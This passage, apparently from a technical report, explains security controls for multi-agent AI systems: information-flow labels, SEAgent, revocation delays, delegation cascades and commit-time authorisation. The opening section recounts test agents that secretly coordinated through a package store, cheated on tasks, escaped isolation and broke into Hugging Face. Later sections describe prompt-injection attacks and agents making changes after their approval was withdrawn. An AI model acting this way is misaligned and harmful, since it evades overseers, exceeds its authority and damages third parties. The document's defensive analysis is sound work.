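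A much larger case, which nobody had staged, occurred in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models. The models had reduced safeguards and ran in isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. Because the agents needed to install software, they could use Artifactory, a shared store of software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents turned this store into a message board. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent posted the first message, asking the others for a missing file. In early July, heavy activity by agents brought the store down, and OpenAI rebuilt it. By 8 July, agents had started a second board, this time putting their messages in folder names.

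The agents then reached the internet through the package store. Many were looking for ways to cheat on their tests, and they suspected that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, held useful material. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into its production systems.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous agent system that gained control of a machine, collected credentials and moved laterally into several internal clusters (groups of connected servers) over a weekend. The company found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI did not trace the intrusion to itself until 20 July, and disclosed the connection the next day.

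OpenAI also let three outside researchers, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, examine the agents' records. They worked unpaid at OpenAI over six days. The counts in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) cover the message board up to 13 July. The published figures measure different parts of the incident.

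| What the figure counts | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that took part in the second message board | About 1,200 | Wijk and colleagues |
| Messages and files they sent | Over 70,000 | Wijk and colleagues |
| Agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face | About 700 | Wijk and colleagues |
| Hugging Face production workers on which agents ran code | 41 | OpenAI |
| Events in the log of the attacker's actions | Over 17,000 | Hugging Face |

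All four routes appear in the two companies' accounts. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents built the first board with a shared credential that OpenAI had given them for fetching packages, and did not need to exploit a flaw. Their job required them to read packages but not to leave files for one another. If 1,200 agents can all read and write the same store, there are 1,200 × 1,199, or about 1.4 million, possible one-way paths between agents, compared with none if they can only read it. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work in July, but the rebuilt store still let agents create folders, which was enough for them to build a second board.

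The agents also got the package store to send requests for them over its own internet connection, which it had for downloading software. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they gave write access, and posted them to the board for the other agents to use.

The board carried instructions as well as information. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorised it. Another agent, which had no more right to authorise an attack than the first, wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and continued. Zhou and Zhang describe the general problem as instructions "acquiring authority merely by entering the agent's context".

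Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% quickly joined in. This rate doesn't apply to agents in general, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and those that found the board were usually stuck on impossible tasks and already looking for a way to cheat.

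No outside attacker had compromised these agents, but some defences assume one. Ji and colleagues, for instance, assume that an agent exceeds its privileges only when hostile input prompts it to. The conditions were unusual, and OpenAI later found that the instructions and controls used in its public products could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. An operator still has to consider the same paths whether an agent departs from its task because of an attacker or its training.

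### Protecting the facts that agents act on

The operator cannot remove the path from `throughput` to actuation, but it can restrict which data passes along it. Write limits are the simplest measure, because the store can enforce them without checking whether a figure is true. The grounding agent could be allowed to write only numbers within the range the equipment can deliver, and only for cells it measures. If each cell had its own grounding agent, a compromised agent could falsify one figure instead of two.

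Plausibility checks catch large false changes better than small ones, but a small one can be enough to change a decision. If the store rejected any throughput figure that differed from the previous one by more than 10%, the false 290 would still pass, because it is only 6.5% below the true figure. Cell 1 is so close to its target that even a small false change alters the decision. An attacker could also lower the figure from 310 to 90 in 12 successive reports, each within the limit.

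A second measurement from customers' devices is a stronger safeguard, provided the two sources are independent. Two grounding agents that use the same model and read the same fault reports could both be misled by the same planted text. The operator also needs a rule for disagreements, because if every disagreement blocks action, a compromised agent can prevent repairs by reporting figures that never match.

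Provenance labels record where each fact came from. The enforcement point should add them, since a compromised agent could lie about its identity in a label it wrote. A conclusion's label should also list the facts that support the conclusion. For example, the evaluation agent may write an approval that depends on a throughput figure from the grounding agent, and a label naming only the evaluation agent would hide that dependence.

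The position of a check determines how many paths it covers. Four influence paths lead from grounding to actuation, and all of them end with a predicate that the actuation agent reads. A check just before the network changes covers all four, as well as paths that start at any other agent. A check on throughput figures stops the error before it can mislead the other agents, but does not catch a false prediction. An operator has reason to use both checks when the action at the end of the chain is dangerous.

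### Information-flow control

Information-flow control turns provenance labels into rules that software can enforce. Each piece of data has an integrity label, which states how far to trust it, and a confidentiality label, which states who may read it. The labels carry over to anything computed from the data. If a program combines x and y to produce z, then in the simplest version

integrity(z) = min(integrity(x), integrity(y))
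readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

A result that combines two inputs is only as trustworthy as the less trustworthy one, and only people who may read both inputs may read it. The system blocks any sensitive action that depends on data that isn't trustworthy enough, and any message that would send data to someone who may not read it.

The idea is much older than language models. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) alongside two recent systems for agents, CaMeL (*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*) and Fides (*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*).

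*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby et al., 2026) explains that both systems combine labels with a separation between two models. A privileged model plans the work and calls the tools, but never reads untrusted data directly. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data and can only return values. CaMeL's privileged model writes its plan as code. In the worked example, the plan might be to take a cell's name from a vendor's fault report, look up the cell's throughput and compare it with the target. Text hidden in the report could not add a step to the plan, because the model that reads the report cannot call tools.

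Garby and colleagues write that both systems report strong results on AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark that Shi and colleagues also used for Progent. But even when the steps are fixed in advance, an attacker can change the values used in them. Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL with a home assistant whose owner asked it to give his daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker's text in the message replaced the ID. The assistant followed the planned steps exactly and gave access to the wrong person. A rule against using IDs from messages to open the door would have stopped the attack, but it would also have blocked the owner's request, since the real ID was in a message too.

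The operator's agents would face this problem constantly. If the grounding agent reads fault reports from outside, its throughput figures have low integrity, and so does any proposal, prediction or approval that depends on them. If actuation requires high integrity, the agents can never repair anything without a person's help. To make the system usable, the operator has to let some check raise a label, for instance when customers' devices confirm the throughput figure. Garby and colleagues point out that information-flow systems often relax their guarantees this way, and that reviewers need to examine those relaxations. An attacker who could satisfy the check with false data would get a trusted label for that data.

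### SEAgent: rules about paths between agents

SEAgent, the system that Ji and colleagues built, applies labels to whole agents, tools and databases instead of individual values. It is a form of mandatory access control, in which a central policy applies to every agent and no agent can loosen it. It works as follows:

1. Developers label each component in advance. The labels state, for example, whether an agent comes from a verified source and how sensitive a tool is.
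2. While the agents work, SEAgent draws a graph with an arrow for every message, tool call and retrieval.
3. Before a tool runs, SEAgent searches the graph for forbidden paths, such as any path from an unverified agent to a tool of more than low sensitivity.
4. It then blocks the call, asks the user or lets the call proceed.

The third step applies even when the path passes through other agents, so it stops the attack on the front door. The lock agent has permission to open the door, but the request started with an unverified search agent.

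On AgentDojo, SEAgent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.1% to zero, compared with 0.8% for IsolateGPT. SEAgent also stopped all the attacks through poisoned knowledge. These results depend on accurate labels, which a language model proposed and people corrected. SEAgent allows any call that matches none of its rules, so it doesn't block a harmful call that nobody thought to forbid. This goes against Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

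Ji and colleagues used API-Bank, a separate benchmark of tool use, to measure how much SEAgent impaired ordinary work. They reported how often the agent made the correct tool calls with SEAgent's memory component switched on.

| Tools the task needs | Without protection | With SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| One | 75.8% | 77.8% |
| Two | 74.4% | 50.0% |
| Three or more | 66.7% | 77.8% |
| Average over all tasks | 73.0% | 68.3% |

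The average difference was modest, but correct calls fell by a third on tasks with two tools. When the researchers combined each conversation into a single request and left the memory component off, the loss on two-tool tasks was only about 8 percentage points. The memory component, which decides what an agent may carry over from earlier requests, may therefore account for much of the loss. Checking the rules added less than a hundredth of a second on average.

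There is much less evidence for containing attacks between agents. It comes from case studies like the one with the front door, because Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for such attacks. They ran a benchmark with teams of five and nine agents, but without labels or rules, so it measured only speed, cost and completed tasks.

SEAgent's graph also fits a shared store poorly. It has arrows from a database to the agents that read it but none from an agent to a database, and SEAgent clears the graph after each request. If the grounding agent writes a false figure and the proposal agent reads it later, the graph does not connect the two. The operator could label the whole store untrusted, but the rule against poisoned knowledge would then block every action above low sensitivity that follows a retrieval, including all repairs. If the operator labelled the store trusted, the rule would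 not block the false figure.

Each fact in a shared store therefore needs a label that lasts as long as the fact does. *SPA* (2026) takes this approach for a single agent that keeps data between requests. The system makes a complete plan before any tool runs, and saved data keeps its integrity and confidentiality labels when a later request uses it. The paper adds a version of AgentDojo that spans several requests, which exposes delayed attacks and the loss of usefulness under strict enforcement. In the operator's store, a throughput figure that the grounding agent wrote in the morning would still count as unconfirmed when the proposal agent read it in the afternoon.

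## What revocation stops and what it cannot undo

Revocation means withdrawing permissions that someone granted earlier. In the Ericsson scheme, a query that names a forbidden predicate ends the agent's session, and the reasoner also deletes the agent's profile:

G_kb := G_kb \ G_auth(A)

Here G_kb is the knowledge base, G_auth(A) is agent A's profile, and \ means "without". The agent's later queries fail because the reasoner has no profile to derive a permission from. Abdelrazek and colleagues call this an "instant-kill" capability and write that it prevents lateral movement.

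### When one forbidden query ends the session

The rule stops an agent that tries to read or write outside its profile, but not a compromised agent that stays within its profile, such as a grounding agent that reports a false throughput of 290 for cell 1.

An attacker can also use the rule to disable a healthy agent. Suppose a line in a fault report leads the proposal agent to look up the status of action 9. The agent isn't allowed to read `status`, so the system revokes its profile after that single query. With no agent to propose remedies, all repairs stop until the operator restores the profile, even though the attacker has gained no permissions.

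A more gradual response would avoid this. The reasoner could refuse and log the query but let the agent continue its permitted work. If the violations continue, it could suspend the agent's writes and alert a person. This gives a compromised agent more attempts, but the refusals reveal nothing about the stored data.

Deleting the profile may not permanently end an agent's access. The algorithm has no rule against registering again, so an agent whose certificate is still valid might obtain a new profile. The operator would need to block the certificate as well. If the reasoner stores the conclusions it derives, such as "the proposal agent may read `throughput`", it must delete those along with the profile.

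### Expiry, checks and pushed signals

Withdrawing a permission has no effect until the change reaches the component that enforces access. With expiring tokens, the store checks only the signature and the expiry time, so it continues to accept a five-minute token for up to five minutes after the operator withdraws the permission behind it. The store can check tokens this way even when it cannot contact the decision point, but the delay before a withdrawal takes effect can be long.

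The store can instead check the current permissions at every request, as the Ericsson reasoner does. Revocation then takes effect with almost no delay, but every query depends on the decision point. If the decision point fails, the store must either refuse all queries or allow them unchecked.

With pushed signals, the store keeps accepting a token until it receives a message to stop. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines standard messages for this purpose, covering "human or robotic users". Separate messages report that a session has ended, that a credential has changed, and that the assessed risk of a user or device has moved between low, medium and high. An operator could suspend an agent's writes at medium risk and end its session at high risk.

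These messages travel over the Shared Signals Framework, which supports both pushing and polling in the draft by Tulshibagwale (2023). Polling adds a delay until the receiver next checks for messages. The sender can be slow too. The profile's sample message about a revoked session is timestamped 168 seconds after the revocation. That gap is only illustrative, but an operator should measure the whole delay, from the decision to revoke to the first refused query, and keep token lifetimes short in case a message gets lost.

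The interoperability profile from the OpenID Foundation (2026) sets minimum features for several uses, including revoked sessions and changed credentials, but does not require services to support all of them, so an operator that relies on a particular kind of message has to confirm that its store acts on it.

### How many queries get through

Suppose a compromised agent sends r queries a second, the operator takes d seconds to detect the compromise, and the withdrawal takes another p seconds to reach the store. The number of queries the agent can make is

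N = r(d + p).

In an invented case, the agent sends 20 queries a second. The table compares detection after 30 seconds with detection after 5.

| How the withdrawal takes effect | Longest delay, p | Queries if detection takes 30 seconds | Queries if detection takes 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute tokens | 300 seconds | 6,600 | 6,100 |
| Pushed signal | 2 seconds | 640 | 140 |
| Check at every query | 0 seconds | 600 | 100 |

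Replacing five-minute tokens with a pushed signal prevents nearly 6,000 queries, and checking at every query instead prevents only 40 more. Almost all the remaining exposure then comes from the 30 seconds before anyone notices, so the operator gains more from faster detection, although it barely matters with five-minute tokens.

If nobody detects the compromise, none of the three methods limits the agent's access, because the agent can renew its token and pass every check. A rate limit helps even then. If the agent's job needs only two queries a second, capping it at that rate cuts every figure in the table by 90%.

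*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) proposes credentials that expire after a fixed number of operations instead of a fixed time. A faster agent then uses up its credential sooner but cannot do more with it. In a simulation with 100 operations per time step, an agent made 6,000 unauthorised calls with a token lasting 60 steps, 2,400 with periodic checks, 500 with a pushed signal and 50 with a credential limited to 50 operations. These results follow directly from the simulation's formulas, so they give little information about real systems. The ranking also changed in another scenario, where periodic checks allowed about 11 unauthorised operations and the pushed signal allowed 108.

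Parakhin counts operations from when the authority revokes the credential, not from when the attacker takes control. In the operator's case, the agent makes 600 queries before detection and renews its credential normally each time. A limit of 50 operations would therefore allow up to 650 in total, compared with 6,600 for five-minute tokens. This is about a tenfold improvement, but counting only from revocation makes it look 120-fold. The store would have to keep the count, because a compromised agent could ignore its own.

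The number of queries is also only a rough measure of harm, because one query can read both `coversCell` facts and one false write can trigger a change to the network. Revocation cannot prevent the damage from the first query, but narrow permissions reduce it.

### Old permissions and new data

Large systems keep copies of their permission lists in several places, and the copies don't all change at once. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google's authorization system handles the resulting "new enemy" problem. For example, Alice removes Bob's access to a document, then asks Charlie to add new material to it. If a server checks Bob's request against permissions from before the removal, Bob can read the new material.

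The order of two permission changes can matter in the same way. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a folder, and Charlie then moves in documents that inherit the folder's permissions. A server that applies the second change without the first would show Bob the documents.

Zanzibar gives every change a timestamp that respects cause and effect, so a change that follows from another always has a later time. When someone saves new content, the application asks Zanzibar for a token, called a zookie, that contains the current time T_c, and stores it with the content. Later checks on that content must use permissions from a time T that satisfies

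T ≥ T_c.

Bob's removal came before the new material, so any permissions recent enough for the check include it.

The operator could do the same with its store. Suppose that at noon it withdraws the proposal agent's permission to read `target`, and at 12:01 its staff enter a new target for intent B. The store would save that time with the new triple. A server whose copy of the permissions dates from 11:59 would then have to get a newer copy before answering a query about the triple.

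The old target of 300 for intent A has an earlier timestamp, so a server might still release it for a short while after noon. This is usually less serious, because the agent could have read that target before it lost the permission. If this delay is unacceptable, the application can require the server to check permission data at least as recent as the withdrawal.

The method is faster than always fetching the latest permissions because most checks can use a nearby copy. Pang and colleagues report that Zanzibar answered more than 95% of checks within 10 milliseconds while storing over two trillion access rules. But the method only puts permission changes and data in the right order. It doesn't detect a compromised agent or shorten the time before someone withdraws its access.

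### Withdrawing access that an agent has passed on

If a revoked agent has delegated some of its access, the system needs a rule for whether the recipients keep it. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) described rules for the same problem in System R, an experimental IBM database in which users could grant one another access to tables and take it back. According to *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997), revoking a user's access under these rules recursively deletes every grant that user made that has no other support.

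System R also records when each grant was made. Suppose Ann grants Ben access at 10:00, Ben grants it to Cal at 11:00, and Dee separately grants it to Ben at 12:00. If Ann revokes her grant, Ben keeps his access through Dee, but Cal loses his, because at 11:00 Ben's access came only from Ann. The result is as if Ann had never made the grant.

Bertino and colleagues added a type of revocation that does not cascade. It would suit an operator that replaces a healthy agent and wants its helpers to keep working. After a compromise, however, it could fail to remove access that the attacker had granted.

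VERA, a recent system for AI agents, handles agents that received authority from several others. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, represent delegations as a graph G with an arrow for each one. Let reach(G) be the set of agents that a chain of arrows connects to a trusted starting point. Withdrawing delegation e removes

reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}),

which is the set of agents whose every chain included e. Unlike System R, VERA considers only which chains exist now, so in the example above Cal would keep his access.

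Suppose the account manager delegates work to the proposal and evaluation agents, both delegate to the prediction agent, and the prediction agent delegates to an outside forecasting service. If the operator withdraws the proposal agent's delegation to the prediction agent, a simple cascade removes both the prediction agent and the forecasting service. VERA removes neither, because the chain through the evaluation agent is still intact.

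Suppose the operator withdraws both delegations to the prediction agent at once. This cuts off the prediction agent and the forecasting service, although withdrawing either delegation alone would remove no access because the other chain would remain intact. A system that calculated the effect of each withdrawal separately and combined the results would leave both with access they should have lost. Liu and colleagues tested this shortcut on 39,991 sets of two to four withdrawals in random graphs, and it missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

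The researchers also recorded 500 runs of workflows built with LangGraph. In the 320 cases where an agent had a second valid source of authority, VERA always preserved the agent and a simple cascade always removed it. Both results follow from the definitions, because the researchers chose cases with a second source. The more useful finding is that such agents are common, at least in these workflows. Of the 25 combinations of workflow and input, 13 had one. Cascades that stayed within one organisation's systems revoked too little, missing all 880 cases in which the revocation should have crossed an organisational boundary.

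VERA's rule suits an operator that wants to end one working relationship. If the prediction agent is compromised, the operator should revoke the agent itself, even if a chain survives. The rule also assumes that any one chain is enough to authorise the work. If policy required authorisation from both the proposal and evaluation agents, the work would have to end when either authorisation was lost. VERA leaves the delivery of revocations to other software, so the delay p still applies.

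Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, describe a way to restrict agents without revoking their credentials. An agent may perform an operation only if it lies in

E = D ∩ C ∩ K,

where D is what the chain of delegation allows, C is what the current state of that branch of work allows, and K is what policy allows given the reported condition of the agent and the relevant agents above it. A branch can be normal, restricted or in "jail", a mode that might permit only reading approved diagnostic data. If a required report is missing or out of date, the system denies the request.

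A security report about one agent can affect both the agents it works for and the agents that work for it. If a monitor reports that the proposal agent is degraded, the prediction agent working for it might keep its permission to read `throughput` but lose its permission to write predictions. If the prediction agent reads hostile text, the system can also restrict the proposal agent's work on the same branch. Unrelated branches continue as before.

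Khan and Syed derive these outcomes from their rules and have run no experiments, so it is unknown how well the model contains an attack or how much legitimate work it blocks. The model also follows delegations, but the operator's agents influence one another mainly through the store. The grounding agent delegates nothing to the proposal agent, so if the grounding agent were reported as compromised, the proposal agent would remain unrestricted while still reading false figures. The operator would have to add these influence paths to the policy.

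### Requests already under way

Revocation can arrive after an agent has submitted a request but before the request takes effect. Suppose the actuation agent reads that action 9 is approved and submits the change, and a reviewer withdraws the approval one second later. If the network controller relies on the earlier check, it carries out the change anyway. Zhou and Zhang describe related cases in which a delegated agent keeps working after its parent has changed the plan, or a retry repeats an operation whose outcome is unknown.

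Commit-time authorization moves the decisive check to the moment when a change becomes permanent. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, requires one complete justification for the exact change, consisting of five parts:

1. A live grant, such as an approval that nobody has withdrawn.
2. Current premises, the facts on which the approval depends.
3. Completed dependencies, such as a required review.
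4. A match between the approved change and the requested one.
5. A valid path, so that the agent is not working on a cancelled branch.

The service checks these conditions and applies the change in a single indivisible step, so nothing can alter between the two.

All five parts must belong to the same approval. Suppose a reviewer approved action 9 for version 7 of cell 2's configuration, and the configuration then moved to version 8. A second reviewer approved the action for version 8 but later withdrew that approval. A service that checked separately for a live approval and for an approval naming the current version would find the first reviewer's live approval and the second reviewer's approval for version 8, although no live approval covers the change. Commit-time authorization rejects this combination. If the second approval were still live, it would be sufficient even though the first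 is outdated.

Santos-Grueiro found 17 published and fixed flaws of this general kind in three agent products, though 13 were in one product. In five, an approval stayed in force after something it depended on had changed, such as a script that someone rewrote after a user approved it. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval did not cover.

A separate experiment tested whether agents notice on their own when approval is withdrawn. Agents worked on 18 service tasks and were told to make changes only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The table shows how often each model completed the task with an unauthorised change when the service did not check authority.

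| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some requests. In the silent condition, the agents often could not find out that their authority had changed, so those results reflect the missing signal as much as the models. Notices helped greatly, but a status tool helped only if the agent used it. After the change in authority, GPT-5.6 Sol used the tool in 34 of 36 runs and Qwen never did. Neither would stop a compromised agent, which can ignore both. A service that checked authority whenever an agent tried to make a change refused all the unauthorised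 changes, but its design guarantees this.

Agents could still do useful work after a refusal. In a set of coding tasks, GPT, Fable and Sonnet tried to publish to the production system after someone had withdrawn their approval without telling them. The service refused all 12 attempts. In 11 of those runs, the agent then published to a test system for which it had separate approval, as its instructions allowed. Santos-Grueiro's software added less than a millisecond on average to operations lasting about 50 milliseconds, compared with a more direct implementation of the same checks.

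Checking the approval and making the change in a single step is harder when one service holds the approval and another makes the change. The approval service can then issue a reservation for the exact change, which works once and soon expires. If the approval service gave the network controller a one-second reservation and the reviewer withdrew the approval half a second later, the controller could still act. If each machine's clock can be wrong by up to ε, a reservation lasting τ can remain usable for up to τ + 2ε. A shorter reservation limits how long the controller can act after the approval is withdrawn, but more legitimate operations will fail because the reservation expires before they finish.

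A long query may also pass its access check, run for a minute and return its results after the agent has lost access. The store can prevent this by checking again just before it sends the answer. The operator also needs a rule for when a revocation interrupts a multi-step network change, because a half-configured cell may work worse than one with either the old or the new configuration.

### Data already read and messages already sent

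Revoking an agent's access does not erase the data it has already read. In Parakhin's example, an agent that has read 50 records still has them in its context after losing its credential. Zhou and Zhang note that cached results can also survive the loss of access to their source. An operator that runs the agent on its own machines can stop the program and delete its context, caches and saved notes. If an outside vendor runs the agent, the operator cannot confirm that the vendor has done the same.

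If the agent read a password or an access token, the operator can make it useless by replacing it. But the operator can't replace a customer's name, and even after a change to the target for intent A, a recipient would still know that it used to be 300.

A delivered message is hard to take back. The operator can send a correction, but the recipient may already have acted on the message or passed it on. For this reason, Santos-Grueiro excludes disclosed information from the guarantees of commit-time authorization. To prevent a disclosure, the system has to check the message before sending it.

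### Retracting facts from the store

Removing the grounding agent stops its next false report but leaves its last one in place. Suppose it reported 290 for cell 1 and the other agents responded with a new remedy, action 10. The store would now contain these facts:

| Fact | Written by | Facts it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| `cell1 throughput 290` | Grounding | None in the store |
| `action10 proposedFor intentA` | Proposal | Cell 1's throughput, intent A's target and the cell it covers |
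| `action10 predictedThroughput 330` | Prediction | The proposal and cell 1's throughput |
| `action10 status approved` | Evaluation | The prediction, the target and the proposal |

Deleting the grounding agent's profile changes none of them. The actuation agent can still read the approval and alter a cell that was working properly. Revoking the evaluation agent's access would not help either, because the approval is already in the store.

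If the store has provenance labels that list the facts behind each conclusion, the operator can retract the false figure and everything that depends on it. A fact f remains valid if it comes from a trusted source or has at least one derivation in which every supporting fact remains valid:

valid(f) ⇔ trusted(f) or, for some derivation S of f, valid(g) for every g in S.

This differs from VERA's rule, which requires only one surviving chain. The approval of action 10 depends on both the false measurement and the target of 300, which the operator's staff entered correctly. VERA's rule would keep the approval because of its link to the target, but the correct target alone cannot justify it.

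The operator should suspend the approvals first, because the actuation agent could act on one while the store is still tracing its origins. The operator can then suspend the predictions and proposals, obtain a new measurement from another source, and let the healthy agents repeat their work. Deleting the value 290 does not restore the earlier 310 unless the store keeps old values, and even then the 310 may be out of date. If the actuation agent has already changed the cell, reversing the change is a new action that needs its own approval.

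The operator must also decide how far back to retract entries. It may know when it detected the compromise but not when the compromise began. If it retracts everything the grounding agent wrote that week, it will also lose the correct figure of 120 for cell 2. The approval of action 9 depends on that figure, so the repair of a slow cell will have to wait. A second measurement from customers' devices would let the operator keep the figure.

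Provenance is harder to record when a language model draws the conclusion. The store can log every fact an agent read, but the log doesn't show which ones affected its answer. Treating all of them as supporting facts is safer, although in a long session almost every conclusion could then depend on almost every measurement. The operator can limit this by starting each evaluation in a fresh session with only the facts it needs. The operator should also archive deleted profiles, because investigators will need to know what each agent could read and write.

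Many organisations lack the records for any of this. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*). These figures are self-reported, and nobody tested whether the respondents could reconstruct an incident. Retracting a conclusion also requires knowing which facts it was based on, and even a complete log of actions may omit them.

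Some effects of a false fact leave nothing to retract. If the grounding agent had reported 310 for cell 2 instead of 120, the proposal agent might have seen no fault and proposed no remedy. The store would then contain no mistaken proposal or approval for the operator to find. To recover, the operator needs a log of the decisions its agents made using the false figure, including those that led to no action, so that the agents can redo them with the correct figure.
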